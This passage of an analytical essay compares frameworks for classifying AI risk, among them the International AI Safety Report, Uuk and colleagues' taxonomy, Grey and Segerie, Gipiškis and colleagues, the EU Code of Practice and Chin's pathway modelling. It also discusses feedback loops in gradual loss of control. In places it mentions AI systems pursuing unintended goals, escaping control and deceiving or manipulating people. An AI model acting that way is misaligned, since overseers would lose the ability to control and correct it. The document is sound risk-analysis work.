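### Five schemes with separate causes

The interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in May 2024, has a chapter on "risk factors". The experts who wrote it define these as conditions that increase the likelihood or impact of risks, and they state that risk factors are distinct from risks. This is very close to the definition of a driver. They list seven technical factors:

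- AI systems have too many uses for anyone to test them all.
- Developers understand little about how their models work inside.
- Systems can pursue goals that nobody intended.
- A faulty system can reach a huge number of users quickly.
- Methods for assessing risk are immature.
- Developers cannot prevent even obviously harmful behaviour in every situation.
- Some developers are building systems that act with less human oversight.

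The four societal factors are competition for market share, regulation that cannot keep pace, opaque systems that make it hard to establish who is liable, and the difficulty of tracking how people train and use models. The chapter attributes the pressure to compete to the costs of AI development. A leading model is very expensive to build but cheap to supply to each extra customer, so the company with the best model may win most of the market. A company that adopts strict safety standards then risks falling behind if its competitors do not. Countries may also compete by offering AI companies lax rules.

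The separation between causes and outcomes is incomplete. Pursuing an unintended goal is a mechanism rather than a background condition. Market concentration is listed as a risk, but the argument for listing it is that it makes other failures spread. For instance, if several banks rely on one model, they may all make the same bad decision at once.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) has two much longer lists, one of 13 risks and one of 50 sources of risk. Both are drawn from 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in a search. The paper uses "systemic" as the EU's AI Act does, to mean large-scale harm to society. The risks include loss of control, damage to democracy, concentration of power and "irreversible change" to society, a category the earlier lists lack. The sources range from biased training data to the tendency to trust machines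 too much.

Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy includes some drivers more than once. Competition is a source three times, as "dangerous development races", "geopolitical competition for superiority" and "winner-take-all dynamics", and it is also among the risks, because the security category includes arms races. Diffusion of responsibility appears twice among the sources, and failures of governance are a risk. Uuk and colleagues suggest that policymakers could use the taxonomy to set priorities, but they deliberately do not judge how plausible any of the risks or sources are.

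Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, divide risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They then add five "risk amplifiers", which make all the others more likely and more severe: race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictable progress. They also explain how a race affects each type of risk:

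- *Misuse*: dangerous capabilities reach criminals before security measures are ready.
- *Misalignment*: developers have less time to test systems and to research how to align them.
- *Systemic risks*: AI becomes part of critical infrastructure before society can adapt.

Grey and Segerie's main categories still mix causes with outcomes. Misuse and misalignment describe how the trouble starts, but most of the systemic risks are end states, such as enfeeblement and value lock-in. Accidents are also an odd amplifier because they do harm themselves. In one of the examples, OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a sign while training a version of the language model GPT-2 and so rewarded it for writing the most offensive text it could. A race, which is another amplifier, makes such mistakes more likely.

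Gipiškis and colleagues, who criticised MIT for mixing causes with effects, sort harms into two groups. Direct harms come from what AI systems produce or do, and include security failures, dangerous content, harm to society and violations of rights. "Negative externalities" include pollution from data centres, inequality and conflict between countries. They classify the sources of risk by five questions instead of putting them in a list:

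1. Is the cause intentional?
2. Does it come from a person, an AI system or both?
3. Did one part fail, or did parts that worked individually interact badly?
4. Is the AI system too capable or not capable enough?
5. Does the risk emerge before or after deployment?

This scheme separates causes from outcomes more than the others do, although its list of harms includes "deception" and "manipulation", which are ways of causing harm. The drawback is that a race between companies doesn't fit among its sources of risk. Gipiškis and colleagues mention competitive dynamics only when they explain externalities.

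The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has more practical force than the other schemes, because developers of the most advanced models can sign it as a way of complying with the AI Act. According to CSET, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other risks and examine where the risks come from, including a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to make things up) and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do.

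The law firm BCLP reports that an appendix lists types of risk, their nature and their sources. A March 2025 draft put irreversibility and cascading effects under "nature", which makes sense because they can apply to any harm. But the sources CSET describes all concern the model and its use, so a company could go through them without considering an AI race.

### A pathway, step by step

Listing causes next to outcomes does not show which causes lead to which outcomes. Ze Shen Chin, who has co-authored work with Gipiškis, tried to supply the connections in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The paper examines six risks in two ways. It first describes each risk along seven dimensions. The table covers three of the six risks.

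| Dimension | Question | Mass-casualty weapons | Gradual loss of control | Geopolitical conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does somebody mean harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful or fail at something useful? | Succeeds | Variable | Variable |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause it? | People | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it come from one agent or several? | One | Several | Variable |
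| Linearity | Does it follow a straight path, or are there loops and cascades? | Straight | Loops and cascades | Loops and cascades |
| Reach | Does it mainly hurt outsiders? | No | No | Yes |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or an effect of an effect? | Direct | Variable | Indirect |

Some answers are debatable. The victims of a biological attack usually have nothing to do with making the weapon, so one could call them outsiders. Chin also gives two answers for gradual loss of control. Its competency and order are "variable" in the table and in the discussion of that risk, but a summary lists it as competent and direct.

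The second method is pathway modelling, which traces how a hazard leads to harm. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. The steps between are these:

1. AI systems become good at many tasks.
2. Companies and other organisations use them widely.
3. People lose the jobs they could live on.
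4. They can no longer afford basic needs.
5. They lose control over their own lives.

Chin thinks it would be hard to intervene at the first step, because people want capable AI for good reasons. Most measures would therefore have to come later, and would involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. There are more places to intervene in a biological attack. Developers can limit what a biological design tool can do, and governments can prepare to contain an outbreak.

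Writing out the steps lets readers compare different routes to the same outcome. In Chin's pathway, people lose control because they are poor. In the *Overview*, they lose it even if society provides for the unemployed, because they stop learning skills. A guaranteed income would block Chin's route at the fourth step but leave the *Overview*'s route open. Someone who saw only "loss of human agency" on a list could easily think that a guaranteed income had solved the problem.

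A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, can combine such routes. It can show that two outcomes share a cause, that one outcome needs several causes together, or that an effect feeds back into its own cause. It can also include both a driver and an end state without implying that they are alternative dangers.

Chin's format of hazard, event and consequence suits sudden disasters best. Environmental damage has no single event because it builds up continuously. For geopolitical conflict, the hazard is a destabilised world, and almost any event could start a war. The AI race comes before the hazard, so it doesn't fit under any of the three headings.

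### Three tests

The table compares the schemes by whether they help people combine probabilities, decide where to intervene and notice feedback loops. These are judgements about how the schemes work, and no study seems to have tested whether people who use one make better estimates or decisions than people who use a mixed list.

| Scheme | Combining probabilities | Placing interventions | Showing loops | Main cost |
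|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | No figures | Partly: lists conditions to change | No | Few links between factors and particular risks |
| Uuk and colleagues | No figures | Partly: 50 places to act, not matched to risks | No | Long lists with repeated drivers |
| Grey and Segerie | Partly: race kept apart from its effects | Yes, especially for racing | In the text | Overlapping categories |
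| Gipiškis and colleagues | Partly: harms kept apart | Yes, by kind of source | Only as "system failures" | No place for a race |
| EU code | Partly: estimates for each risk | Yes, for the developer | No | Little on conditions outside the company |
| Chin | No figures, but shows what to estimate | Yes, at each step | Says that they exist | Six risks, with one scenario each |

The EU code comes closest to producing usable probability estimates. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign the code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each risk. A race has no estimate of its own and can only raise or lower the others, so drivers and end states are not double counted. But the four risks can still overlap, because an AI system that escapes control might carry out a cyberattack. Chin gives a more complicated example, in which a race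 between countries leads an authoritarian government to use AI for a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons.

Handling such overlaps properly means estimating how likely each outcome is with and without each cause. For Uuk and colleagues' lists, that would involve 13 × 50 = 650 possible links between sources and risks, and 50 × 49 = 2,450 more between the sources themselves. Most of these links are probably weak enough to ignore, but somebody would have to decide which. According to the interim report, methods in 2024 were too immature for any good quantitative analysis of AI risk. Chin leaves probabilities to future research.

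**Interventions.** Separating causes from outcomes helps most here. Grey and Segerie argue that drug companies, which also compete fiercely, rarely cut corners on safety because regulators must approve a drug before anyone can sell it, companies are liable for the harm it does, and patients and insurers prefer medicines with a proven record. Competition continues, but skipping safety tests no longer gives a company an advantage. In September 2025, Grey and Segerie wrote that AI development lacked such mechanisms. The analogy is imperfect because a drug has a limited set of uses that a trial can test and a general-purpose AI system does not. But it shows that a government can weaken the link between a driver and its effects without removing the driver, a possibility that an entry listing only "AI race" leaves out.

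The intended reader also matters. The EU code is for developers, so it makes sense that the sources of risk it lists are things developers can examine. A government that relied on the code alone would overlook measures that only governments can take. The interim report, by contrast, names competition and weak regulation as risk factors, but its chapter on reducing risk covers only technical measures, not political or legal ones.

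A feedback loop can change how fast a problem grows, and neither a mixed list of causes and outcomes nor two separate lists show this. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies hand 5% of all decisions to AI every year. They will have handed over everything after 20 years. If the skills people lose each year make the next year's handover a fifth larger, the companies will reach that point in the ninth year. After four years the difference is still small, 27% instead of 20%, so a government that waited for clear evidence of a loop might have little time left.

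Grey and Segerie describe this loop in words, adding that each decision to use AI can be sensible by itself, but society may reach a point where going back is practically impossible. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, which covers feedback loops, but explains the pathway in only one direction, from capable AI to people who cannot afford to live. An arrow from the last step back to the second would show that people with less control over their lives are less able to resist further automation. Someone would still have to estimate the strength of that effect, and the estimate would largely determine whether the slow pathway is expected to take decades or only a few years.
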